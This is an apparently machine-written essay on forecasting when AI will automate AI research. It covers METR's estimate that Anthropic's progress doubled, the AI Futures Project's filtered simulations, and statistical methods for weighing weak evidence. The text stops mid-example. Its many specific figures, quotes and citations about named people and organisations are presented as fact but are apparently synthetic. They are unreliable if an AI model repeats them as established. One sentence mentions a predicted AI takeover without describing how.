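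The forecasters' disagreement also suggests that the anchors constrain the date only weakly. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same three anchors, but their final medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, a spread of 26 months. Later adjustments explain only part of that spread.

The agreement shows that Kokotajlo's guesses are consistent with each other. It would support the date more strongly if a different person had set the inputs for each method without seeing the others' results.

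### Adjusting for what the model leaves out

All three forecasters adjusted the model's output to reach an all-things-considered forecast.

| August 2026 forecast for an Automated Coder | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

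Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier, because of the comparison with AI 2027, and narrowed the range slightly because his anchors agreed.

Lifland moved his dates later for two reasons. The model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, but he suspects that data will slow progress somewhat more than this assumption implies. He also allows for undiscovered mistakes, a precaution that corrections to the AI 2027 model had already justified once. In December, these two adjustments had moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032. He allowed less for unknown mistakes in the new model because the team had tested it more thoroughly.

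One model's errors are weak evidence about which direction the next model will be wrong in, so unknown mistakes are a better reason to widen a forecast than to shift it in one direction. In December, Lifland thought the model's unadjusted output was too early, but by August his adjusted median was even earlier than that output. This doesn't prove the adjustment was wrong, because the Automated Coder hasn't arrived and new data also moved the forecast.

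Halstead mostly widened his forecast distribution. The model gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent. He also had specific worries, including that unreliable reasoning or poor alignment might hold back uplift from AI even as its technical skill improved.

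The forecasters adjusted the model's takeoff estimates in both directions. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could speed up takeoff. In December Lifland therefore raised the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 per cent. Halstead wrote his adjustments as rules that others could rerun. In each simulation, he capped takeoff at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, with equal probability. He also gave each simulation a 25 per cent chance of a six-month minimum, in case real research has delays that the model leaves out.

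The team had recently found one such delay, the time needed to train a new AI. Until August, the model left this out and applied better algorithms to the leading AI immediately. Including it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The August forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it down. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this; some of the team had already been assuming it, while others had not thought about it much. Clarifying this assumption may therefore account for a small part of the change in the forecasts since April.

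## The November 2026 forecasts built on a partly redacted measurement

The August forecasts lasted less than three months. On 5 November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was the main reason. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. In August even Kokotajlo, the team's most aggressive forecaster, had given only a 50 per cent chance of one before 2029.

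METR's estimate comes closer than any survey or coding trial to what takeoff models are meant to predict, which is how much AI speeds up overall AI progress. But outsiders can check only part of the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The investigation behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) ran from 12 August to 29 October. The fullest summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), puts the effort at two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems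 or its unreleased models.

According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year up to October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The claim is that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year, compared with its pace over METR's baseline period, which begins in March 2024.

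METR rounded this to "around twice" and limited it to well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear goals and checkable results. It added that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

### How firm the 1.9 is

Index points have no natural size, so to say that progress doubled, METR has to assume that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as one gained in 2024. This assumption depends on how hard one thinks the benchmark questions are. Under other reasonable assumptions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of analysis matters more than the sampling error. Models are also reaching the top scores on most of the benchmarks, which leaves the few remaining hard ones to determine the trend.

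Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Neither explanation is obviously right, and they have different implications for whether 1.9 is too high.

The apparent steepening of the trend could also be a one-off jump from a bigger model, since Claude Mythos belonged to a new and larger family. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with this explanation, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's graph rule it out. With them, the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

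dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, replots the graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the points well. METR had argued against a different hypothesis, a jump with no change of slope. The difference matters for forecasting because a steeper slope, unlike a one-time jump, also raises the later rate of progress.

There is some support from outside the index. In August Anthropic had said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. These figures still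 rest on Anthropic's data, so they do little to rule out a bias in how Anthropic tests its own models.

### The 80 per cent, and what Anthropic removed

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, when the trend first steepened. It guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, "perhaps" about 80 per cent.

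METR itself uses the word "guess", but the interviews suggest a mechanism. One researcher said that ideas often used to go untried because they took a day or two just to code and run, and that AI makes it possible to try more of them. Others have AI monitor running experiments or take measurements that used to be too much trouble, and some give an agent ten ideas at once. But METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life".

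None of this yields a figure of 80 per cent, and the evidence that might is missing from the public version. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been removed and to say which findings depended on it.

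METR saw the redacted evidence and reached a firm view about compute, so Mowshowitz treats that evidence as stronger than the public evidence. But METR also writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret it. So METR found the redacted evidence informative but not conclusive. A public graph supports the 1.9, while accepting the 80 per cent depends mainly on trusting METR's judgement.

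### From 2x and 80 per cent to 1.7x

The AI Futures Project needed the part of the acceleration that comes from AI, because its model predicts only that part. The project put that part at 1.7x.

If several causes each multiply the pace, 80 per cent of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. If their effects add, 80 per cent of the extra speed gives 1 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8. Starting from the fitted 1.9 instead of the rounded 2, the two methods give 1.67 and 1.72. The published 1.7 is therefore reasonable under either method. The choice of inputs changes the result far more than the choice of method, as the table shows for the multiplying version.

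| Total acceleration | Where it comes from | Due to AI if its share is 80% | Due to AI if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1x | 1.0x |
| 1.4x | All developers included | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 1.63x | Jump at Mythos plus a new slope | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 2x | METR's overall judgement | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 3x | High end that would not surprise METR | 2.4x | 1.7x |

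Even the most aggressive version of the August model, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of 1.7x or more by November 2026. The team's approximate reproduction of the AI 2027 scenario's trend reached 1.7x in about April 2027. On this measure progress was five months ahead of the scenario, although in August Kokotajlo had judged that events overall were moving only about 75 per cent as fast.

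### What doubled progress requires of researchers

Ajeya Cotra, whose *Bio Anchors* supplied the training requirement for the 2023 model, now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a doubling of overall progress means a much larger speed-up for researchers.

Progress in effective compute comes from better algorithms (software progress) and from more training compute. If only software progress speeds up, it has to speed up by more than overall progress does. If each normally contributes half, software progress has to triple for overall progress to double, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If software normally contributes two thirds, a 2.5-times speedup is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

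Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally and computing power stays on its old trend, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling progress then takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.

| Overall progress | Software progress, if normally half the total | Labour uplift needed at first |
|---|---|---|
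| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.7x | 2.4x | 5.8x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x |

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She guesses that after several months of this, researchers now need an uplift of about 10x. Anthropic staff have informally put it at about 12x.

This is serial uplift, which she compares to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. With Forethought's exponent of 0.3 for extra staff, tripling software progress by hiring alone would take nearly 40 times as much labour.

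The match between 10x and 12x is weak evidence for either figure, because staff have overestimated their own uplift before and Cotra's figure could easily be 4 or 20 with slightly different assumptions. Her arithmetic is more useful for showing how badly the new estimate fits the old ones. In August Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2x. Even if all research labour had been twice as productive, software progress would have been only 1.4 times as fast and overall progress 1.2 times. Raising overall progress from there to 1.7x takes a labour uplift of 5.8x, which is more than two doublings of the extra speed. At his five months per doubling, that should have taken most of a year.

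The August estimate of uplift may have been much too low, labour may matter more than the square root implies, or METR's estimate may be too high. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Ryan Greenblatt, whose uplift estimates had helped keep Kokotajlo's figure low, had expected an acceleration of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early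 warning threshold.

### Keeping only the simulations that fit

The AI Futures Project did not rebuild its model in the five days after METR's report. It kept the equations and the ranges for the parameters, and filtered the output:

1. Draw a value for every parameter from its distribution and run the simulation.
2. Record how much AI is speeding up overall progress in November 2026 in that run.
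3. Discard the run unless the figure matches METR's, at about 1.7x.
4. Repeat many times, then look at when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives in the runs that are left.

This is a crude way to apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Parameter values that often lead to 1.7x become more common among the remaining runs. The method needs no new equations and automatically accounts for correlations between parameters.

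The median arrival date in the surviving runs is February 2027, three months after the update. This is earlier than a straight-line projection gives, partly because AI in those runs usually has better research taste by September 2026, typically at the level of a median human researcher. The date is also earlier because those runs include the further speed-up as AI takes over more of the work.

The team then added a second condition, that AI was already speeding up progress by 1.2x in May 2026. This made the forecast date later, even though the condition is an extra sign of acceleration. Runs that reach 1.7x in November have usually risen quickly from a lower level, and requiring 1.2x in May excludes the ones that rose fastest.

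Raising the May estimate from 1.1x to 1.2x, a change far smaller than anyone's margin of error, makes the projected wait for 10x progress about 50% longer. Going from 1.1x to 1.7x in six months multiplies the extra speed above 1x by seven, which means it doubles every 2.1 months. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x multiplies it by 3.5, so it doubles every 3.3 months. If growth continued at those rates, progress would reach ten times its old pace after about 8 more months in the first case and 12 in the second.

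### Why the tail is a bad place to stand

Fewer than 4 in 100 of Kokotajlo's runs had reached 1.7x, so the filtered forecast comes from the edge of his distribution. Modellers usually think hardest about the middle of each parameter's range, and much less about the extremes or about combinations in which several parameters are extreme at once. If a distribution gave an unlikely value a 1 per cent chance instead of 3 per cent, few people would notice, because the median would hardly move, but the change can substantially alter the forecast after filtering.

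A single figure also can't show why a run reached 1.7x. AI may already have excellent research taste in one run, while in another its taste may be poor but cheap, fast coding may help research more than expected. Both runs pass the filter, but the first is close to a Superhuman AI Researcher and the second may be years away. The proportion of each kind among the runs that pass depends on the original guesses.

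Filtering can't select an explanation that the equations leave out, either. The team explored several hypotheses for why the model had been wrong, including different parameter values and changes to its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Its first leading candidate is that coding by AI just short of an Automated Coder helps research more than the model assumes. If so, filtering will misattribute gains from coding to good taste, and the February date will be too early. The interviews at Anthropic give this some support, since researchers mostly described AI writing code and running experiments for them.

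A more basic reason to doubt a model after a surprise like this is that a rival model may have given the result a higher probability. Suppose someone was 90 per cent confident in the August model, which gave the new figure a 4 per cent chance, and 10 per cent confident in a rival that would have given it 40 per cent. Multiplying each confidence by the matching chance gives weights of 0.036 for the August model and 0.040 for the rival, so the rival is now slightly more likely. The filter does not make this comparison and continues to forecast with the August model.

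It also treats METR's estimate as exact. Suppose the prior probability of 4 per cent is right, and METR would report a figure this high 80 per cent of the time if AI had sped up progress by 1.7x or more, and 10 per cent of the time if it hadn't. The chance that the acceleration is real would then be only 25 per cent. If the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent instead, the chance would be 77 per cent. Both figures fall short of the certainty that the filter assumes. METR's access makes a low false-alarm rate more plausible, but the many ways to analyse the index make a higher one more plausible.

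### The simpler extrapolations

The team supplemented the filtered model with several short calculations, most of which leave out any further speed-up from automation.

| Method | Predicted date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, 1.7x in November | February 2027 |
| Filtered model, with 1.2x in May as well | Later than February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
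| Uplift gained per index point, extended in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's reported levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. For uplift per index point, the date is December if staff reports of past uplift are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and all the gains came since. The method with the latest date relies on self-reports, which may be too high, and on an exponential curve, which the team suspects rises too slowly.

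Of these forecasts, the straight-line projection of taste best shows how much METR's result matters. Its date, September 2027, is ten months after the update. If that assumes twice the old pace, the same progress would take about 14 months at 1.4 times the old pace and 20 months, until mid-2028, with no acceleration. Rejecting METR's estimate entirely would therefore move the date by less than a year. The current gap between AI's research taste and that of the best human teams is a bigger uncertainty, and nobody has measured it.

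The methods also share most of their evidence. Nearly all of them use Anthropic's index, its staff surveys or its figures on automation. Their agreement on 2027 would hold if one equation were wrong, but perhaps not if Anthropic's measurements of itself were biased.

The team's members gave chances of 35 to 65 per cent that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Others who read METR's report reached quite different views. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of reactions, reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

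### Other causes, and a longer road to superintelligence

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew uncomfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a slow takeoff often accept that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt the next step because an AI that excels at machine learning may still lack data from other fields. METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds about that. The objection doesn't affect the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but it is a strong reason not to treat the 35 to 65 per cent as a consequence of the same measurement.

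He also suspects that growth in experiment compute drove part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. Cotra's calculation multiplies labour by experiment compute, so if Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend implied, a tripling of software progress would need a labour uplift of 4.5x instead of 9x.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, which is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. On the public capabilities index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up then,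 but it doubled in speed in late 2025 and growth has looked roughly linear since. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents in 2024 were not good enough.

This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and if it were the full explanation, AI's contribution would be close to 1x and the filter would have kept the wrong runs. METR's guess of 80 per cent refers to the present, though, and draws on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. A late gain from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic on a steeper but straight line, while help from AI should keep making the line steeper. METR fitted one straight line to everything after October 2025, so its figure of 1.9 doesn't show which explanation is right, but another year of scores might.

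### A sharper break in OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to the results. In this fit, loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

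According to that fit, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, more than in the previous three years combined. But two joined lines have four adjustable numbers, and 13 models leave few points for estimating the second slope.

The timing may also have an ordinary cause. In gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that in about March 2026 a model code-named Spud put two years of research into use at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also described Spud as the result of two years of research. In gw's view, fixing the pretraining problem let the company quickly train a few larger models on its existing computing power. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and thinks METR should have included it.

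If the fast stretch is entirely a backlog, the slope should be averaged over the whole period. The fitted lines fall by about 0.19 over the four years from late 2022, or 0.047 a year. That is about twice the earlier slope instead of seven times, and it involves no acceleration in the underlying research. The backlog would also run out, so the fall should slow in 2027.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies commit not to pass certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems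 and write code. It would therefore miss the cause that nostalgebraist proposes for Anthropic's acceleration. Loss can also fall without an equal gain in what models can do.

OpenAI's results seem to be a case of the second kind. Its loss breaks from the old trend, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index does. A takeoff model fitted to OpenAI's loss would therefore show a sevenfold acceleration in 2026, while one fitted to either index would show no break. METR's tests of public models still show fast progress in the skills that matter for AI research, though Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those skills are getting harder to measure.

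On 5 December three METR researchers suggested a reason for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. The Swedish site Techkoll summarised it in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they gain from producing more output, such as longer reasoning, before they answer. If OpenAI's newest models gain less from this than earlier ones did, much better pretraining could still lead to ordinary benchmark scores. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports.

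## How much weight weak evidence deserves

When measurements disagree as much as OpenAI's loss curve and its benchmark scores do, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each. Statisticians have rules for this, most of them short enough to work through by hand. The rules require an estimate of how far wrong each figure is likely to be, which takeoff forecasters rarely give.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

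A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses this example in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and a beer with a hundred scores 4.88.

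Statisticians call this shrinkage. They pull an estimate towards a prior, and they pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

(m/τ² + x/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

The prior has centre m and standard deviation τ (tau). The new estimate is x, and its error has standard deviation s.

Errors in r, the returns to research, tend to multiply, so the calculation works better with logarithms. In an invented example, a forecaster's prior for r is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of ln 2 (a factor of two either way), and a new study puts r at 2.8. If the study's typical error is a factor of three (s = ln 3), the study gets 28 per cent of the weight and the adjusted value is about 1.3. If the typical error is only a factor of 1.5, the study gets 75 per cent of the weight and the adjusted value is about 2.2.

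| Centre of the prior | Adjusted r if the study's error is a factor of 3 | Adjusted r if the error is a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

With the weaker study, the prior determines whether the estimate of r is above or below 1, so a forecaster with weak data has to justify the prior at least as carefully as the data.

Choosing a prior is hard because it requires a reference class. Karnofsky asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and notes that nobody has the averages for these groups. The same problem arises for r. For a new study of image recognition, the other five fields that Erdil and colleagues analysed seem to support a prior centred on 1, since their geometric mean is about 1.0. Adding the long-run figure of 7 for computer hardware raises the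 mean to 1.4. The five fields also vary more than the invented prior allows, although some of that variation is estimation error.

The width of the prior also matters. David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's essay, considered a health programme that supposedly saves a life for $100, and assumed that this figure puts it in the top 5 per cent of similar charities. A typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95 per cent differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

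Karnofsky rejects two ways of avoiding the choice of a prior: taking the estimate literally on the grounds that one has no real prior, and cutting it by an arbitrary percentage to be safe. He rejects the arbitrary cut because the right discount depends on how unreliable the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior.

Shrinkage would have changed the November 2026 forecast, which treated METR's estimate of AI's contribution, 1.7x, as exact. Suppose the August model's median for that month was 1.2x, with a 4 per cent chance of 1.7x or more, and METR's typical error is a factor of 1.5. The adjusted figure is then about 1.3x. Doubling the width of the August model's distribution, because such a surprise suggests it was too narrow, raises the figure to 1.4x. These inputs are illustrative, but a forecaster would need to trust METR's estimate much more than the August model to end up close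 to 1.7x.

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed with Karnofsky that estimates need adjusting, but objected to using a bell curve for extreme cases. With a bell-curve prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of X with an error as large as X is adjusted to X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so the larger claim ends up with the smaller adjusted estimate. That result depends on the prior having thin tails. With fatter tails, extreme values are more common and a surprising estimate deserves more credit. Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so there are no past cases to show how fat the tail should be.

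Shrinkage also helps correct the bias that arises when people focus on the highest estimates. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, by Luke Muehlhauser, explains why the option with the highest estimated value usually disappoints even if every estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate is usually highest partly because its error happened to be upward. If the true value of r is 1 and ten teams estimate it, each typically erring by a factor of two, the highest estimate will be around 2.9. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) discusses Muehlhauser's and Karnofsky's adjustments as the existing proposals for handling this problem, and both adjustments require a prior.

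### Estimates that share their errors

Averaging several estimates reduces the error, but by less if they tend to be wrong in the same direction. If n estimates each have an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The mean of five independent estimates with equal variance has 20 per cent of the variance of a single estimate. If the correlation ρ between each pair of estimates is 0.6, the mean has 68 per cent of the variance of a single estimate, so the five are worth about one and a half independent estimates. At that correlation, the figure stays above 60 per cent however many estimates are averaged.

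Shared errors also make the estimates look more reliable than they are. A shared error moves all the estimates in the same direction, so their spread reflects only the errors they don't share. With five estimates and a ρ of 0.6, a standard error calculated from the spread will typically be about a third of the true standard error.

Agreement between studies should move a forecast less when their errors are correlated. For example, five studies might all put r at 2.8, each with a typical error of a factor of three. Under the prior centred on 1, if the errors are independent, the adjusted value rises from 1.3 with one study to 2.0 with all five. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it rises only to 1.5.

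Takeoff estimates share errors because they use the same data, the same equations or the same person's judgement, as Kokotajlo's three agreeing anchors do. Nobody has measured ρ for them, but the formula still shows what kind of evidence to look for next. Five more estimates of the same kind would reduce the remaining variance from 68 to 64 per cent of the original, while one independent estimate, properly weighted, would reduce it to about 40 per cent. A randomised trial at another company would therefore add more than several new calculations from Anthropic's staff surveys, even if it were no more accurate than any one of them.

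### Averaging over curves

Sometimes a forecaster doesn't know which curve is right. Model averaging gives each curve a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

P(event) = w₁ · P₁(event) + w₂ · P₂(event) + …

The three curves drawn through METR's 2019 and 2025 measurements reach ten-year tasks in 2032 (the exponential), early 2029 and early 2027. Ignoring uncertainty within each curve, a forecaster who gives them weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent should put the chance of ten-year tasks before 2030 at 50 per cent. Averaging the dates with those weights would give 2030, which none of the curves predicts. For an infinite horizon, there would be no average date, because the exponential never reaches one.

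New data should change the weights according to Bayes' theorem. GPT-5's horizon would hardly have changed them, because the exponential and the faster curve had predicted almost the same result. Until a measurement favours one curve over the other, the forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's initial choice of weights. Moving 20 percentage points of weight to the exponential would cut the chance of ten-year tasks before 2030 from 50 to 30 per cent.

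The rule also assumes that one of the listed curves is right. If they are all wrong, it still gives most of the weight to the one that fits best, so a forecaster should reserve some probability for outcomes that none of them predicts.

Calculating the weights precisely may not be worth the effort. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) cites six comparisons for economic and election forecasts, and in five of them a plain average was more accurate than a Bayesian method of combining forecasts.

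### Testing the experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a well-known method for giving some experts more weight than others, which risk analysts have used for questions about nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. The experts first answer test questions to which only the organisers know the answers. For each quantity they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values should fall in these intervals.

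The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. Here are the scores for three invented experts who each answer 20 questions.

| True values in each of the four intervals | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.0 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

Cooke's method weights experts by multiplying their calibration score by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, so that nobody can get a high weight by giving uselessly wide ranges. The organisers can also drop anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen score. An expert whose 90 per cent ranges miss half the true values would get almost no weight, whatever their job title.

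None of the surveys behind the takeoff models appears to have tested its respondents this way. Surveys could ask respondents to predict METR's next time horizon, a company's revenue in six months or the result of an unpublished productivity trial. METR's first developer study in effect included such a question, and the developers got it wrong. This is a good reason to give less weight to other people's reports of their own uplift.

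Evidence on unequal weights is mixed. In their own studies, Cooke and co-authors have found that unequal weights usually improve on equal weights, but other researchers dispute how large the gain is on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Green and Armstrong describe 15 experiments in which 264 people gave ranges for 311 quantities. None of 13 complex ways of combining the answers gave better point forecasts than a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme answers and averages the rest. Green and Armstrong also cite support for unequal weights when earlier results show which methods work best under the same conditions.

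Those conditions are the main difficulty for takeoff. Someone who predicts next year's benchmarks well may have no special insight into what happens when AI does all the research. We can use test questions to identify overconfident experts, but not to find out who is an expert on events that have no precedent.

### Simple and complex methods

Takeoff models range from Kokotajlo's one-line uplift formula to simulations with dozens of parameters. Green and Armstrong searched for evidence on whether complexity makes forecasts more accurate and found 97 comparisons in 32 papers. In 81 of those comparisons, the simple method was at least as accurate. In the 25 papers with quantitative comparisons, the complex methods' errors were 27 per cent larger on average.

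Green and Armstrong count a method as simple if the people using the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has, so Forethought's four-line simulation might count as simple. They did the ratings themselves, call them crude and don't claim that the 27 per cent figure is definitive. One paper's authors disagreed with how Green and Armstrong had interpreted it.

The M competitions, run by Spyros Makridakis and colleagues, provide a separate test by comparing participants' forecasts of large collections of real data, such as sales or economic indicators. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) describes how the findings changed over 40 years. In a 1979 study that preceded the competitions, a forecast that assumed no change apart from seasonal variation was 1.4 per cent more accurate than the leading sophisticated method. The first two competitions had similar results.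 In the fourth, which used 100,000 data series, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning won, with errors 9.4 per cent smaller than those of a benchmark that combined simple methods.

Teams in the fifth competition forecast Walmart's sales over the next 28 days. According to *M5 accuracy competition* (2021), the winner's errors were 22.4 per cent smaller than those of the best simple benchmark. But only 415 of 5,507 teams beat that benchmark, and more than half failed to beat a forecast that sales would stay at their latest level. Another 257 teams had a submission that would have beaten the best benchmark but chose a worse one.

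Forecasters disagree about the lesson. Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues, in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, argue that complex methods won't succeed again as they did in the fifth competition. *Is there a golden rule?* (2015) supports caution in forecasting but rejects the idea that any simple rule applies automatically.

Complex methods won when teams had thousands of related series to learn from and could test their forecasts against outcomes. Teams made 88,136 submissions in the fifth competition, most of them while a public leaderboard showed their scores. Takeoff forecasters have a few short series and no outcomes, so they have good reason to start with a simple method and ask what each addition improves.

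Weak evidence is not a good reason to expect the simple trend to continue. When a trend's future is uncertain, Green and Armstrong recommend damping it, which means assuming that growth will gradually slow. Damping METR's seven-month doubling time in 2025 would have produced an even worse forecast than extending it, because growth sped up. Their evidence on unusual events is also thin. In one study of two new government programmes, asking experts to discuss similar cases reduced errors by up to 54 per cent compared with unaided judgement. But a new government programme resembles earlier ones much more closely than automated AI research resembles anything in the past.

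### Firm predictions from loose parameters

In physics and biology, a model can predict well even when nobody knows the values of most of its parameters. James Sethna and colleagues at Cornell University call such models "sloppy". In 2007 they published an analysis of 17 models from systems biology, which describe processes inside living things. In every model, a few "stiff" combinations of parameters strongly affect how well the model fits the data. Other combinations, also called "sloppy", can change by large factors with hardly any effect on the fit, because a change in one parameter makes up for a change in another.

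A prediction is firm if it depends mainly on stiff combinations. Suppose the logarithm of a prediction is a·u + b·v, where the stiff combination u has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the sloppy combination v, independent of u, has a standard deviation of 1.

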